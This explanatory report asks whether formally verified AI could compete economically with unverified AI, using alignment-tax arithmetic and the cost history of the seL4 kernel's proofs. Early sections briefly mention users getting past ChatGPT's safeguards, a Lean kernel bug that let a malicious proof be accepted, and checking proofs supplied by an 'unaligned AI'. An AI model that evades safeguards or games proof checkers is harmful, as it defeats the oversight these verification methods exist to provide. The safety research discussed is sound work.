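# Could formally verified AI compete economically with unverified AI?

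## What verified AI means and how its extra cost is counted

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Unlike testing, which checks a program on only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers were applying formal verification to microprocessors, operating systems, compilers and cryptographic code long before the current generation of AI.

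AI developers mostly rely on testing, including red-teaming, in which people attack a model before release and the developers fix the failures they find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that red-teaming can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI systems to come with proofs or other quantitative guarantees, and they argue that such systems could stay competitive with systems that have none. Proofs take time and money, and a developer who pays for them has to compete with developers who don't.

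### What a proof of a sorting function covers

Verifying a program starts with a specification, which states what the program should do precisely enough for a computer to work with. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Princeton's teaching material on verified algorithms, uses the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Both requirements are necessary, because a function that always returns an empty list would meet the first, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and a function that returns its input unchanged would meet the second.

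Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The proof first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list in order and neither loses nor duplicates anything. The empty list is already in order, so the function correctly sorts a list of one number, then a list of two, and so on for any length. This method, called mathematical induction, allows a page-long proof to cover infinitely many inputs.

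A person, or now a language model, writes this argument in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The program's small core, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The finished theorem doesn't cover speed or memory. Insertion sort can need about half a trillion comparisons to sort a million numbers, and the proof is valid however long that takes. The theorem also doesn't show that the two clauses were the right ones. As Princeton puts it, "you can't prove that you have the right specification". The chapter partly addresses this by defining "in order" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions, and proving that the definitions agree. Even so, proving the sort correct directly from the any-two-positions definition is far longer and harder. Software Foundations'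 *Insertion Sort*, the 2023 version of the chapter, concludes that the wording of a specification can greatly change the difficulty of the proof. The choice of wording therefore affects the cost of verification.

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving: the specification, the mathematical model of the machine, the checker and the hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, shows what can go wrong, using the example of lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Another AI agent tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's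 own code, but it had found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. It had also found that a 156-byte file with a false size in its header could crash the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered.

Checkers also fail, though rarely. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. A separately written checker did not have this bug but had another, and an attacker could have exploited both in the same proof.

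### Why checking is cheap and finding is dear

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) liken a proof to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that anyone can check efficiently. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from what came before. Programmers have written independent checkers for Lean in Rust, Haskell, C# and even the typesetting language TeX, with varying success, according to the list at Lean's Kernel Arena.

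Finding a proof is a search, and the hard part is usually guessing the intermediate facts that the rest of the proof needs. TimSort, the standard sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, is an example. It cuts a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and merges them, keeping the run lengths in a small array. The array is big enough only if every run is longer than the next two put together. TimSort's code checked this for only the three most recent runs, on the assumption that it would then hold for all of them. In 2013 a group at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, tried to prove TimSort correct and failed. De Gouw and de Boer report that the assumption was false and that the group built inputs that made the program crash. The group then changed the code to check four runs and proved the new version correct. The proof took more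 than two million inference steps, which is little work for a computer, but people also had to do thousands of steps by hand. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the work on seL4, a whole operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, at about 25 person-years for design, code and proof together.

This gap between checking and finding is the main reason to think that verification could become cheap. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a developer can hand the expensive search to an AI without trusting the AI. Lean's reference manual describes a procedure for this. Someone writes the theorem in a secure environment and leaves the proof blank, and a tool then checks that the submitted proof proves that exact theorem. The manual recommends the procedure for a few high-risk situations, including "unaligned AI". Letting the AI choose the theorem too would be less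 safe.

### Three things that "formally verified AI" can mean

A company could truthfully put the words "formally verified" on an AI product after proving any of three quite different things.

A developer may have proved properties of the software around the model, meaning the code that serves its answers, the sandbox that confines it, and the permission system that controls which files and accounts it can access. This report calls this proved software. A proof of the sandbox could establish that no program the model runs can write outside its own directory. It would not show whether the model gives good medical advice, or limit what the model writes in an email it has permission to send.

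Or the company may sell proved outputs, meaning code or plans with a proof attached, such as lean-zip. The theorem about compression would still hold even if the model that produced lean-zip were unreliable or hostile, provided the trusted base is sound. The assurance covers only that one output.

The most ambitious version is a proved network, where the theorem is about the neural network itself. For an image classifier, the theorem might be that changing a picture by less than a certain amount never alters its label. For a chatbot, the obstacle is the specification, because nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful answer" as a mathematical statement about billions of numerical weights.

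Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee that covers an AI agent together with the hardware and software around it. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is accurate. If the verifier checks each action before the agent takes it, this is a case of proved outputs, with actions in place of programs. The world model becomes part of the trusted base, so the proof cannot rule out a danger that the model's builders left out.

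The costs also arise at different times. When engineers change proved software, they have to update its proof. Each proved output needs its own proof, so the cost grows with use. A proved network needs a new proof whenever a developer retrains it, because retraining produces a different network.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe its alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and used the term for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* says the tax probably falls somewhere between zero and the worst case, in which a system would lose all of its performance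 by being aligned. It also gives Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to find developers willing to accept it or to do research that lowers it.

The term fits proof a little loosely, since a system can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm that the specification never mentioned. As a measure of cost it works well enough. If Cv is the cost of the verified system and Cu the cost of an unverified one that does the same job over the same period, the tax is

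T = (Cv − Cu) / Cu

A tax of 0.2, or 20%, means that the verified system costs a fifth more. The verified system's cost breaks down as

Cv = Cu + specification + first proof + maintenance + running cost + delay + lost capability

The extra cost of verified AI is the sum of four costs, minus the cost of any testing the proof lets the developer drop. The first is specification, which means deciding what to prove and stating it exactly. The second is the first proof, which takes labour, computing or both. The third is maintenance, which keeps the proof valid as the system changes. The fourth is running cost, which covers whatever the proof adds to daily operation, such as a check before every action.

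Delay and lost capability are easy to overlook because they don't appear as expenses. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance and date from cost to help discuss how unaligned AIs might outcompete aligned ones. In one of the essay's scenarios, the first very capable AI takes everything, so a system twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In a slower market, the same delay would mean losing some months of profit. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that ordinary alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, once the company could reuse data and code.

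For lost capability Leike suggests a conversion into money, namely the extra computing a safer model needs to win back the performance it lost. A model that must answer every question twice and keep the better answer carries a 100% tax. (Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks. By the rule of the first example it should be 30%, since only three of the four attempts are extra.)

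A percentage increase in cost is also unclear unless its base is stated. Leike supposes that alignment work is 1% of the cost of developing a new model, and that a tax of 1,000% applies only to that work. The work then costs 11% of the original budget, and the whole project costs 10% more. Similarly, a permission system might cost ten times as much with a proof as without one, but still cost little compared with training the model.

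Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily. The evidence offered is weak, as Leike partly concedes. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, but the products differed in other ways too. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, the performance tax was negative, because most customers preferred it to GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses that the alignment work cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Proof is less likely to make customers prefer a product, because it mostly prevents events that they would otherwise seldom have seen, whereas they could see that InstructGPT was more helpful.

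### When a proof pays for itself

What a developer gets for the tax is a lower chance of failure. Let pu be the probability that the unverified system fails badly during its life, pv the same probability for the verified one, and B the loss from such a failure that the developer itself bears, in lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The proof pays when

Cv − Cu < (pu − pv) × B

Dividing both sides by Cu gives the limit on the tax worth paying, T < (pu − pv) × B / Cu. If some customers will pay extra for a proved product, that income also goes on the right-hand side, but losses that fall on other people are left out.

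The numbers in this example are invented. A company plans to spend $10 million over three years on an AI agent that will run code on its customers' machines. It considers proving the sandbox and the permission system correct, so this is a case of proved software.

| Extra cost of the verified version (invented figures) | $ million |
|---|---|
| Specification | 0.3 |
| First proof | 0.5 |
| Maintenance over three years | 0.6 |
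| Running cost | 0.1 |
| Delay | 0.4 |
| Lost capability | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The tax is 2.0 / 10, or 20%. Suppose the proof cuts the chance of a serious breach from 5% to 1%, with some risk remaining because the trusted base may contain errors. If a breach would cost the company $30 million, the proof is worth 0.04 × $30 million = $1.2 million, which is less than the $2.0 million it costs. The proof would be worth more than it costs only if a breach would cost more than $50 million.

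If AI cut the cost of the first proof and its maintenance by 90%, those two items would fall from $1.1 million to $0.11 million. The total would drop to $1.01 million, and the proof would be worth more than it costs. But the other four items would still come to $0.9 million, a tax of 9% that cheaper proofs do not reduce. A company that stood to lose only $20 million from a breach would value the proof at $0.8 million, and would turn it down even if the first proof and its maintenance were free.

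## The seL4 kernel: what the first proof cost

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the machine. (The kernel of a proof assistant is an unrelated use of the word.) A bug in an operating-system kernel can damage anything on the computer, because no other software can contain the fault. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only a few basic jobs, such as switching between programs, passing messages between them and controlling which memory each can use. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This leaves 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language.

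A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales designed the seL4 kernel and finished proving its C code correct in July 2009. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that they knew of no other complete general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, which means that the code does exactly what its specification says. The team later published an itemised account of the effort, so seL4 is a good starting point for estimating what a proof costs.

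### Three descriptions of one kernel

Using a method called refinement, the team described the kernel three times, in increasing detail, and proved that each later description allows only behavior that the one before it allows. *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues), a shorter version of the 2009 paper with the same title, shows how this works for the scheduler, which decides what task runs next.

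The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. It allows the scheduler to pick any task that is ready to run, or a built-in idle task. This freedom is deliberate, and even a scheduler that always picked the idle task would satisfy this rule.

The executable specification adds detail about how the kernel works. The team first wrote a working prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language that is easier to reason about than C, and ran ordinary programs on it in a hardware simulator. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle. In this specification, the scheduler searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority, and runs the first ready task it finds. The queues duplicate information from each task's own record for speed, so the team had to prove that the two always match.

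The C code does the same job with pointers and arrays. Engineers wrote it by hand from the prototype, because an automatic translation would have left few chances to optimize it for speed. They avoided features of C that are awkward to reason about, such as "goto".

To link two levels, the proof treats each as a machine that moves from state to state. A relation R pairs each detailed state s with an abstract state σ that it represents. The team then had to prove, for every possible step:

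If R(s, σ) holds and the detailed machine can step from s to s′, then the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

By induction, two machines that start in matching states still match after any number of steps. The team proved this for the executable and abstract specifications, then for the C code and the executable specification. Together the two proofs show that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. The model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem also covers malicious ones.

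Most of the labour went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. One invariant is that every backward link in a list points to the correct item. This has to be proved for the whole kernel, not just the code that edits the list, because a stray write to memory anywhere could break it. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first of the two refinement proofs.

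If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, overrun a buffer or get stuck in an endless loop. The 2009 proof covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It assumed that the other 1,200 lines, which start the kernel up, were correct, along with the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team found another 144 while proving it. More testing might have found some of those 144 too, because the kernel had seen only light use by then.

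### What the project cost

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the effort. Its figures for the first proof are rough estimates, which the team calls conservative, rather than logged hours.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9.0 |
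| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8.0 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Other published totals differ mainly in what they include. The 20 person-year total leaves out the 2.2 for writing the kernel. According to Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, the 25 person-years that the team often quotes also include exploratory work and models that it later dropped. The work specific to seL4 is reported as either 11 or 12 person-years because the two refinement proofs took 11 and the specifications bring the total to 11.5. Reported proof lengths also differ in what they include. The refinement proofs are 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or 19 per line of C, while the often-quoted 200,000 lines include libraries and tool-generated proofs.

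The half person-year for specifications is small because it leaves out most of the work of deciding how the kernel should behave, which went into the prototype.

An article once put the cost of developing formally verified software at 25 times the cost of developing software with no verification or testing. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the seL4 team, guessed on the seL4 mailing list that the writer had started from the project's figure of 25 person-years. That figure would imply a multiple of 25 only if an unverified kernel took one person-year to develop.

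The multiple depends on what counts as the verified system's cost and what it is compared with. The table below uses three baselines. The first is the 2.2 person-years the team spent writing seL4. The second is the 4 person-years that SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from lines of code, gives for a conventional project of this size. The third is the 6 person-years a team in Karlsruhe spent on Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from the same family. The last row is the team's forecast for verifying another, similar kernel. The multiples and the middle row's cost per line are calculated from the 2014 figures.

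| What is counted | Person-years | Multiple of 2.2 | Multiple of 4 | Multiple of 6 | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, proof and tools | 22.7 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 3.8 | $362 |
| Kernel and proof, without tools | 13.7 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 | $218 |
| Forecast for a second kernel | 8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | $127 |

The team's own summaries give different cost multiples, probably because they use different rows and baselines. In 2014, Klein and colleagues wrote that a second kernel would cost only twice as much as a conventional one. Klein's *Proof Engineering* (2016) put the cost at two to three times that of good embedded-systems development. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later overview by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gave a multiple of about five, citing the 2014 analysis.

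The middle row is the best evidence for a developer who already has the tools, because the last row is only a forecast. It gives an alignment tax of about 520% relative to the 2.2 person-years. That is probably too high, since an unverified seL4 would have needed more debugging later. The tax is about 130% relative to Pistachio.

The forecast assumes that the same team would verify a similar kernel by the same method. The papers' estimate is 2 person-years for the kernel and 6 for the proof, and Trustworthy Systems gives a looser figure of under 10 in total. Experience could plausibly cut the proof effort from 11.5 person-years to 6, but a new team would have to gain that experience first.

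The first proof made later ones cheaper. The team next took about seven person-months to prove integrity, the property that a program can change data only with permission. They proved it for the much simpler abstract specification, and because the first proof had shown that the C code refines that specification, the result also held for the code. The team estimated that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken ten times as long. Proving integrity and confidentiality together added $78 per line of code.

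The cost per line also depends on the price of labour. Klein's earlier paper gives about $700 a line for all 25 person-years and under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel proof. These figures imply about $244,000 per person-year, whereas the 2014 figures imply about $139,000. The "under $350" and the later $362 are close only by coincidence, because the $362 includes the tools and is based on a lower labour price. None of these figures includes the cost of later changes to the kernel.

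seL4 lost little speed by being verified. The most important operation in a microkernel is passing a message from one program to another. In 2014, seL4's verified code for this took 227 processor cycles. A comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code took 206 on the same chip, and the team's fastest unverified version of seL4 took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying that version too, but small gains in speed didn't always justify a new proof.

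### Comparisons with Pistachio and certified software

The two-to-three-times comparison with Pistachio is reasonable in some ways, since experienced university researchers built both kernels and both belong to the L4 family. But Pistachio's 6 person-years exclude later bug-hunting, so the real gap may be smaller.

But the comparison leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools, and including them raises the multiple to nearly four. Pistachio's six person-years may also be well above what an unverified seL4 would have taken, since the seL4 team wrote its own kernel in 2.2. The team partly credits the Haskell prototype for the low figure and recommends the method even to developers who don't plan to verify anything. If the team is right, developers can get some of the benefit of designing for proof without doing the proof.

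The team also compares seL4 with software certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation with seven levels. The team's rule of thumb is that certification at level 6 costs $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4. The 2009 paper gave these figures as $10,000 and $87 million, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo".

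Even the corrected figure has weak support, because it is a vendor's estimate for a mixture of work, some of it unfinished at the time. Klein took it from *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* (Hart, 2004). Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sold a microkernel called INTEGRITY, and was arguing that Linux was unsuitable for military radios. In a single sentence, Hart wrote that validation costs "approach $1000 per line of code", referring both to a flight-safety validation that Green Hills had completed and to a Common Criteria certification that was still under way. *An interview with Green Hills Software's CTO David Kleidermacher* (Schnakenburg, 2009) was still reporting the certification as news in February 2009.

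Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security and proof is only one part of certification. But Klein argues that proof is the most expensive part, and that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property. That is a fair argument about the strength of the evidence, but the seL4 budget didn't cover certification, so a supplier who needed a certificate would also have to pay for the evaluation. The comparison is useful for defence and aviation suppliers, who have to pay for high assurance anyway. Most AI developers don't, so the comparison with ordinary software matters more for them.

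### Predicting the effort for larger systems

A company planning a proof needs an estimate before it starts. The team tried several ways of producing one from the seL4 records, beginning with function points, an industry measure of a program's size based on what it does for its users. Function points are normally counted from a requirements document, but seL4 had none, so the team used its user manual. For the kernel's individual operations, the correlation between function points and lines of C was only 0.19, which could easily be chance. The manual may have been a poor substitute, and this was only one kernel. The size of the executable specification had a much stronger correlation, 0.95.

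Proof length was also a good guide to labour. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues found that effort in nine projects connected with seL4 rose in proportion to the number of lines of proof. This held both across projects and across individual contributions, though the number of lines per week differed considerably between the two analyses.

Proof length, however, grows faster than the size of the statement being proved. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) measured the size of each statement by the number of distinct definitions it depends on. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that number, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* reports that the data covered 15,018 lemmas,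 the intermediate theorems of a larger proof.

The quadratic growth may come from how seL4's invariants work. A kernel twice the size has roughly twice as many invariants and twice as many operations that might break them, so there are four times as many combinations to check.

The relation has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool. In most cases it is strong only if the researchers ignore definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows for certain which those are until the proof exists. The team expects an experienced engineer to be able to guess them. The relation also doesn't hold for proofs in general. A wider survey that Klein and colleagues describe found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 published proof collections, although software verification was the best represented field among those that fit.

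If specification size is proportional to code size, proof size to the square of specification size, and effort to proof size, then effort is proportional to the square of code size. Klein and colleagues treat this as an indication rather than a finished model, partly because the size of a lemma is not the same as the size of a whole specification.

For large systems, it matters a lot whether proof effort grows in proportion to code size or with its square. Suppose a system has 870,000 lines, 100 times as many as seL4, and start from the forecast of 6 person-years for a second kernel's proof. With proportional growth, the larger system's proof would take 600 person-years, or about $83 million at the 2014 labour cost. With square growth, it would take 60,000 person-years and cost about $8.3 billion. Both figures assume that people write the proofs, as they did for seL4, rather than AI.

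The larger figure also assumes that almost every part of the system can affect every other, as in a microkernel. If engineers could divide the system into 100 parts that interact only in a few specified ways, the proof would take closer to 600 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. Klein expected ordinary application code to suit this approach better than seL4 did. Even so, Klein thought in 2010 that full proofs might at best cover hundreds of thousands of lines within a few years, and that systems of millions of lines were out of reach.

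Klein proposed instead to prove only the part that has to be trusted. The example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. Its design includes several copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code, and relies on seL4 to confine them in case they are hostile. Apart from the kernel, the only component that has to behave correctly is a program of about 2,000 lines, which wipes and restarts the connection at each switch. Proving that the design keeps the networks apart took three to four weeks in Isabelle. That proof was about a model of the device, and in 2010 the team had not yet verified the program's code.

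Boeing later tested the approach by running seL4 on the mission computer of its Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, with Linux confined in the same way. Klein and colleagues report that a team of professional attackers, starting with full control of Linux, could not break out to affect the rest of the system, although the same team had succeeded against earlier versions of the test vehicles. They add that this does not prove security. A proved sandbox around an AI model could cost about the same however large the model became, because the proof would cover only the sandbox.

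### Heiser's case for cheaper verification

Gernot Heiser, another member of the seL4 team, argued in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, that better programming languages could close the remaining gap. His team had designed a language called Cogent, which rules out many common errors before any proof begins. Its compiler translates each program into C and produces a proof that the translation is correct. People then have to prove only that the Cogent program meets its specification, which Heiser expected to save a third to a half of the effort. The post gives seL4's cost as under $400 a line without the tools, although the 2014 figure of $362 includes them.

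The team tried this on a file system called BilbyFS and verified two of its operations, about 500 lines of Cogent. The work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. BilbyFS is also easier to divide into separate parts than a microkernel, so the language doesn't explain all of the reduction in effort. The Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as hand-written C versions, an overhead that Heiser thought a better compiler could remove.

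Heiser warns against concluding much from such small samples, because effort grows roughly with the square of size. Taken literally, that rule makes the result look worse. If 8,700 lines took 1.4 person-years per thousand, 500 lines should take only about 0.08 per thousand, far less than the 0.6 the team needed. A line of Cogent may do more than a line of C, or the rule may not hold for programs this small. Either way, the trial can't show how much effort Cogent would save on a whole kernel.

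Heiser's goal is also more modest than his post's title. He hoped to bring the cost of verified software down to that of ordinary software within a few years. For verified software to be cheaper, developers would also have to save money on finding and fixing bugs after release. Heiser expects such savings but doesn't estimate their size.

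## The seL4 kernel after 2009: keeping proofs up to date

The 2009 budget left out the cost of keeping the proof up to date after release, which is also when Heiser expects the savings to come. A proof applies to one exact version of a program. When engineers change the program, the proof assistant rechecks the proof against the new version, and people have to fix every step that no longer follows. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls this upkeep one of the biggest costs of formal proofs.

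### How a small change breaks many proofs

Klein and colleagues give the example of an invariant that every task ready to run is in one of seL4's scheduler queues. Suppose the engineers want to speed up the kernel by leaving the running task out of the queues. The change might take only a few lines of code.

The invariant is now false whenever a task is running, so the team has to replace it with a weaker one: every ready task except the running one is in a queue. Each kernel operation came with a proof that it preserves the old invariant, and all those proofs now have the wrong conclusion, even where the operation's code hasn't changed. Most will probably work again after small edits. But any operation that switches to a different task now has to put the previous one back in a queue, and the team has to prove that it always does.

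Proofs that relied on the old invariant break too. The kernel function setPriority moves a task from the queue for its old priority to the queue for its new one. People writing proofs about it could assume that every ready task was in a queue, but now they also have to consider ready tasks that aren't. The C code happens to handle this case correctly, because it checks whether the task is in a queue before moving it, but someone still has to prove that. The team also has to redo the refinement proofs for the changes to the executable specification and the C code. Only the abstract specification stays the same, since it doesn't mention queues.

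Changes to a function's interface spread in a similar way. If a function can return a new error, the proof about every function that calls it has to cover that error.

A change can break a proof even when it doesn't alter what the program does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested this on small Lean programs. In one test they moved the body of a function called lastDigit into a new helper function, leaving only a call to the helper in lastDigit. Almost all the hand-written proofs in the collection begin by replacing a function's name with its definition. After the move, this step produced only the call to the helper, which Lean could not simplify, so Lean rejected the proof.

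Hand-written proofs still worked after only 4.3% of restructurings like this one, and proofs from three specialised language models still worked after 13–27%. But most of the breaks were trivial. When Mandiga and Li tried changing a single name, it repaired 51 of 54 failures among the hand-written proofs and 58 of 85 among the models' proofs. The number of broken proofs is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to fix them. The programs were also tiny, and none had anything like a kernel-wide invariant.

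### What changes cost the seL4 team

Klein and colleagues could not measure the cost of change precisely, but they reported their experience with four kinds of change.

| Change | Work to design and write it | Work to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect | Not reported | Low, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| New system call that runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day | Under 1 person-week |
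| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported (under 5% of the code) | About 1 person-year |

A capability in seL4 is a token that identifies an object and gives its holder certain rights over it. After finishing the first of the two refinement proofs, the team added reply capabilities, which made it faster for one program to call another and get an answer. This change broke key invariants about how the kernel used capabilities. Re-verification took about a person-year, which the paper puts at 17% of the original proof effort.

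The 17% figure probably refers to the effort up to that point, because one person-year is 17% of about six. The two finished refinement proofs took 11 person-years, so the change took about 9% as much effort as they did. For its size, it still took more effort than the original proof. Five per cent of 8,700 lines is 435, so the team spent at least 2.3 person-years per thousand changed lines, compared with about 1.3 for the original.

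The addition of interrupts, page tables and address spaces was far larger. It changed about 12% of the existing Haskell prototype and added another 37%, yet re-verification took only 32% of the effort already invested. The new features left most existing invariants unchanged but introduced many new ones, each of which the team had to prove for the whole kernel. Reply capabilities still took at least five times as much effort per line of code.

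The size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much proof work it will require. It matters more whether the change contradicts something that many other proofs rely on, and engineers may not know that until they try the change. Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting this work "a bit of a black art" on the seL4 mailing list. He wrote that many cases were easy to predict, but that a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof.

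The team made all four kinds of change while it was still building the first proof or soon afterwards, so mostly the same people wrote and repaired the proofs. A company that hired a contractor to write a proof and then lost touch with them would probably pay more to repair it.

Fixing implementation bugs is a common reason to change code, and a verified kernel needs fewer of these fixes. It still needs some because the proofs rest on assumptions and don't cover all of the code. According to its release notes, seL4 16.0.0 (2026) mainly addresses these two gaps, and it fixes a possible kernel crash on 32-bit Arm processors.

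### Ports and new features since 2009

In 2015, Klein wrote that the team usually changed the verified code to add features, simplify the interface or improve performance. It also changed proofs when the code stayed the same, to prove new properties, automate more of the work or make later maintenance easier. Some of these changes only tidied the proofs. For example, *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, by Bourke, Daum and colleagues, describes Levity, a tool that moves lemmas to the files where they belong.

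Klein thought the upkeep was significant but sustainable. The team kept it manageable partly by choosing changes that suited the existing design. It tried out new features without proofs on an experimental branch, where some had waited for a while because they needed more work before anyone could verify them. Anyone who wanted a verified port to a new processor had to fund it, unless it was already on the team's agenda.

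Better real-time support was on Klein's list in January 2015. seL4 now provides it in a version called MCS, which can strictly limit how much processor time each task gets. The July 2026 release was the first to announce a functional correctness proof for MCS, and only for 64-bit RISC-V processors. Work on the proof for 64-bit Arm was continuing. In a March 2026 overview of seL4, Heiser expected the MCS verification to be finished in 2027. Customers could use MCS unverified in the meantime, but had to wait years for the proof. For a developer in a fast-moving market, that delay could matter more than the labour of proving the code correct.

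The standard version of seL4 gained a proof of confidentiality on AArch64 in 2026, which means that a program cannot learn information without permission. Proofcraft, a company founded by members of the seL4 team, announced the proof in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, having already proved functional correctness and integrity there. The team had proved confidentiality on an older Arm processor years earlier, but Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Summit 2026 abstracts that the AArch64 proofs had to cover virtual processors and floating-point units for the first time. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where data can remain after the kernel switches to another program. Ruling out leaks through these registers took new proof techniques.

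Neither account gives a figure for how much work the port took. Heiser does give the total length of the proofs, which has grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million, while the kernel has grown only to 10,000–12,000 lines. At the 2009 rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, another 800,000 lines would take 80 person-years, or nearly five a year. This crude estimate is probably too high, because engineers can adapt much of a port's proof from an existing one and their tools have improved. Much of the work also went into new proofs rather than repairs. Each property needs a separate proof for each processor and version of the kernel, and the team has to maintain them all. Heiser thinks only highly reusable software can justify this effort.

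Research projects can also break existing proofs. Rob Sison, of the University of New South Wales, has been working on proofs that seL4 stops programs from leaking information through timing. In the same collection of abstracts, Sison reports that this work used to break many of the existing correctness proofs, until the team rethought its approach and removed the main cause. Results can also become outdated when nobody changes the code. The team once calculated the longest time that any seL4 operation could take, but Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings the analysis depended on. The team has since redone the analysis for RISC-V.

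### Tools that repair proofs

Talia Ringer and colleagues have built tools that fix broken proofs automatically. The first, PUMPKIN PATCH, takes a person's update to one proof after a change to a Rocq specification and turns it into a patch for other proofs that broke for the same reason.

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) introduced PUMPKIN Pi, which repairs proofs after a data type changes. Suppose a library represents whole numbers in unary, where every number is either zero or one more than another number. This is convenient for proofs but slow to run, so the engineers switch to binary. Proofs by induction now fail because they go from each number to the next, whereas binary numbers are made of digits.

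*Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) describes a way to update proofs when a data type changes. For both the old and new types, the engineer supplies matching ways to build a value and a matching way to reason about every value. If binary numbers replaced unary ones, the binary parts would be a zero, an "add one" operation and a rule that allows induction by adding one. The tool breaks each old proof down into uses of the unary parts and replaces them with their binary counterparts. The paper extends this method to types in which different representations count as the same value, as 1/2 and 2/4 do.

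An engineer does this setup once, and the tool can then convert every proof that uses the type. This saves the most work when a type appears in hundreds of proofs. But the method requires the old and new types to carry the same information. It could not have repaired the proofs that reply capabilities broke, because the old invariants had become false and someone had to work out new ones.

### Language models on seL4's existing proofs

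Because seL4's proofs are public, researchers often use them to test language models. In the usual test, they give a model the statement of an existing theorem without its proof and count how many of its attempts Isabelle accepts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, designed AutoReal for organisations that want to run a small model on their own machines. They had a language model explain about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the steps and explanations. The trained model is given a theorem with the relevant definitions and lemmas, and writes the whole proof without running Isabelle along the way. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems.

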